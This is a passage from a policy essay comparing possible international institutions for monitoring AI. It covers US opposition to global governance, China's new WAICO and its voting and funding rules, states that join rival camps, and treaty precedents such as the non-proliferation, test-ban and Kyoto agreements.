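The United States has rejected global governance of AI more firmly than it has rejected talks with China. Mint's *US totally rejects global AI governance* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 that the Trump administration would "totally reject" such governance. He said centralised control in the name of safety could lead to tyranny, and criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for maintaining an atmosphere of fear. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) adds that he wanted AI governance to be "local" and offered other countries American technology, loans and technical volunteers.

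The administration repeated the message in June at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, asked governments to see AI as an opportunity rather than mainly as something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that Kratsios was pressing the G20 group of large economies for lighter regulation.

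Offers of technology are harder to trust when the supplier can withdraw them. India sought reassurance after American restrictions on Anthropic, and said Washington had promised it continued access to AI (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). A country that depends on American models would have to consider the risk of losing access before voting against the United States on an AI board.

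The clearest sign of change came on 20 September, when the United States and China pledged to hold further talks on AI safety. This is consistent with Kratsios's position, because a deal between two governments needs no international bureaucracy. But the pledge falls far short of an agreement to let Chinese inspectors into a data centre in Texas.

### WAICO and its founding agreement

China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Brazil, Serbia and Cuba (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and five others signed at the end of July,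 according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026), and China counted 38 founding members by 12 August.

Russia's Foreign Ministry published WAICO's founding agreement, and Magliveras, a professor of international law, has examined it article by article (2026). WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat. All members sit on the Council with one vote each, so the founders did not have to divide seats on a smaller board. The Council needs two thirds of its members present to make decisions, and it tries to reach them by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, 26 must attend, and 18 votes are enough if all 26 vote.

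WAICO's Council sets annual contributions using the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and may also consider members' wealth. With the Council's approval, WAICO can accept money from governments, companies and individuals, or earn revenue from joint projects. Such gifts may not distort its purposes. But Sytnik, a Russian member of a BRICS expert council, writes in the commentary *Интеллектуальное большинство* that the agreement does not limit how much one donor may give, require a public register of donations or provide a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A single large donor, most likely China or a Chinese company, could therefore gain the kind of influence that donors who earmark their gifts have at the WHO.

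China has one of 38 votes in WAICO, but its informal power is likely to be much greater. It hosts the headquarters and, as Sytnik notes, keeps the treaty's official records. It has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system. The agreement asks for regional balance in the Secretariat but does not require posts to rotate. It provides no permanent scientific panel or binding arbitration. A member that thought the Secretariat favoured China could complain to the Council or leave with a year's notice.

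WAICO is meant to spread civilian AI, train people, match suppliers with users, and coordinate standards and policies. It is not a monitoring body, but its purposes include addressing AI risks and its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a monitoring office. Inspectors would still need a member's consent to enter its data centres. Among the 38 founders, only China has leading frontier labs, so the most important member to inspect would also be the host.

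*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a June 2026 paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compares 15 AI governance bodies and texts. Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined membership open to every state with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues call WAICO an example of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to challenge existing ones. However, they scored WAICO on China's proposals and several rivals on negotiated legal texts, which may exaggerate the differences.

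WAICO's members already want different things from it. At its first summit, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics, demanded affordable access to computing power and condemned American and Israeli military use of AI, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If WAICO becomes a forum for such disputes, the United States will have another reason to stay away.

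It is not yet clear whether WAICO legally exists. The agreement needs three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founders to do so. Russia accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but also as the date of Russia's decree.

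Magliveras points out that such a low requirement has risks. With three members, two could hold a meeting and decide for the whole organisation. China would have a strong position in so small a group, and states that joined later would inherit the organisation's first budget and staff.

### States that join more than one camp

Many governments want to avoid committing to one side. Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Singapore, another member of Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation when Sytnik wrote. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

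Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. It has not adopted this as a rule. If it does, Kazakhstan could have to choose between access to American chips and a vote in the Shanghai organisation.

Rival organisations can help smaller states, which can get better terms by threatening to join a competitor, but they mostly harm monitoring. A lab under pressure from one inspectorate could move its next training run to a country that belongs only to the other, as shipowners register vessels in countries with lenient rules. The two inspectorates could prevent this by accepting each other's reports, but they would first have to agree on what counts as a training run and let each other check their methods.

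### Three ways to begin

President Stubb and Prime Minister Støre left the form of the institution open in the Call for Control. This postpones the dispute about seats and lets the United States or China help write the rules later. Either could have refused to join a body that others had already designed. But it also lets governments that support the Call put off choosing between three very different starting points.

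| Who begins | What they could monitor | Most likely capture | How it could widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Data centres with about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data | The two governments protect their labs together | Other states join in return for seats, access or help with chip controls |
| A coalition without them | Data centres on members' territory, models sold there and members' exports of chip equipment | The largest market or supplier writes the rules for its own industry | Labs accept inspections to reach the market, and their governments follow |
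| All UN members | At first, mainly incidents and what governments report | A voting majority, or powerful states through money and senior posts | Members add inspection powers under a treaty |

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of what matters. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty shows that other states can still change a treaty that two rivals start. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a committee of mostly non-nuclear states. Those states obtained a promise of disarmament negotiations and limited the treaty's first term to 25 years. They had this influence because the treaty would have been pointless without their signatures.

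Kenya would have less influence over an AI treaty, because the United States and China could inspect each other's labs without it. They would find it harder to ignore the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose sales records they would need to look for secret data centres. Those three countries could demand board seats and a date for admitting other countries in return for their help. Without such conditions, the United States and China might relax the rules whenever it suited them both, or the arrangement might collapse along with their relations, as US-Russian inspections under New START did.

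A coalition without the United States could begin sooner. Its members could inspect American-owned data centres on their own territory and refuse to admit untested models to their markets. But most of the world's AI computing power would be out of its reach. The United States could also respond with tariffs or cut off access to American models, and a coalition whose hospitals and banks relied on those models would find that pressure hard to resist.

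Countries may leave a treaty if their rivals stay outside it. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines began without the United States, Russia or China, but it reduced the use and trade of mines and eventually attracted more than 160 members. Russia never joined, however, and Finland left in January 2026 because it wanted mines to defend its border. A coalition that restricted its members' AI developers could also lose members if American and Chinese models kept improving. Testing only the models on sale would burden members less.

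The coalition's largest members could also capture it. A group led by the European Union might choose thresholds that suited European developers, and American labs would have no government on the board to object. Founders that want the United States and China to join later should leave seats for them and avoid rules they could never accept. China took 15 years to negotiate its entry into the World Trade Organization and had to accept conditions that did not apply to founding members. It is unlikely to accept such terms again in AI, where it is one of the two leading countries.

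A universal UN body would have the broadest support but the least power at the start. The General Assembly can create bodies such as the scientific panel, whose members it appointed despite an American vote against them, but it cannot force a country to admit inspectors. Oweke says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the UN's existing AI bodies cannot gain stronger powers before their review in 2027 or 2028, although members can propose new resolutions at any time. He calls winning American support "an extremely uphill task". In the same article, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the UN concentrate on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

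Such an office could start useful monitoring before a full treaty existed. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. An AI office could collect incident reports, satellite images of data centres and voluntary records of chip sales. But it could not see what the chips were computing, just as the test-ban organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

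The test-ban treaty has not entered into force because 44 named countries must ratify it and nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. WAICO requires only three. An AI treaty could instead require ratification by a set number of states that together hold a minimum share of computing power. In Epoch AI's data, all countries except the United States hold about 25 per cent of capacity, so a minimum above that would let the United States block the treaty. At 20 per cent, China and several other countries could bring it into force, but the American-led coalition could also do so without China.

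The Kyoto Protocol on climate had a rule of this kind. It could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions ratified it. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

The most promising approach is probably for the United States and China to agree on inspections of large training runs. While they negotiate, a coalition could test models and a UN office could collect incident reports, without either waiting for the other. The supplier states should ask for their seats before the first inspection, while Washington and Beijing still need the suppliers' export records to make the agreement work.
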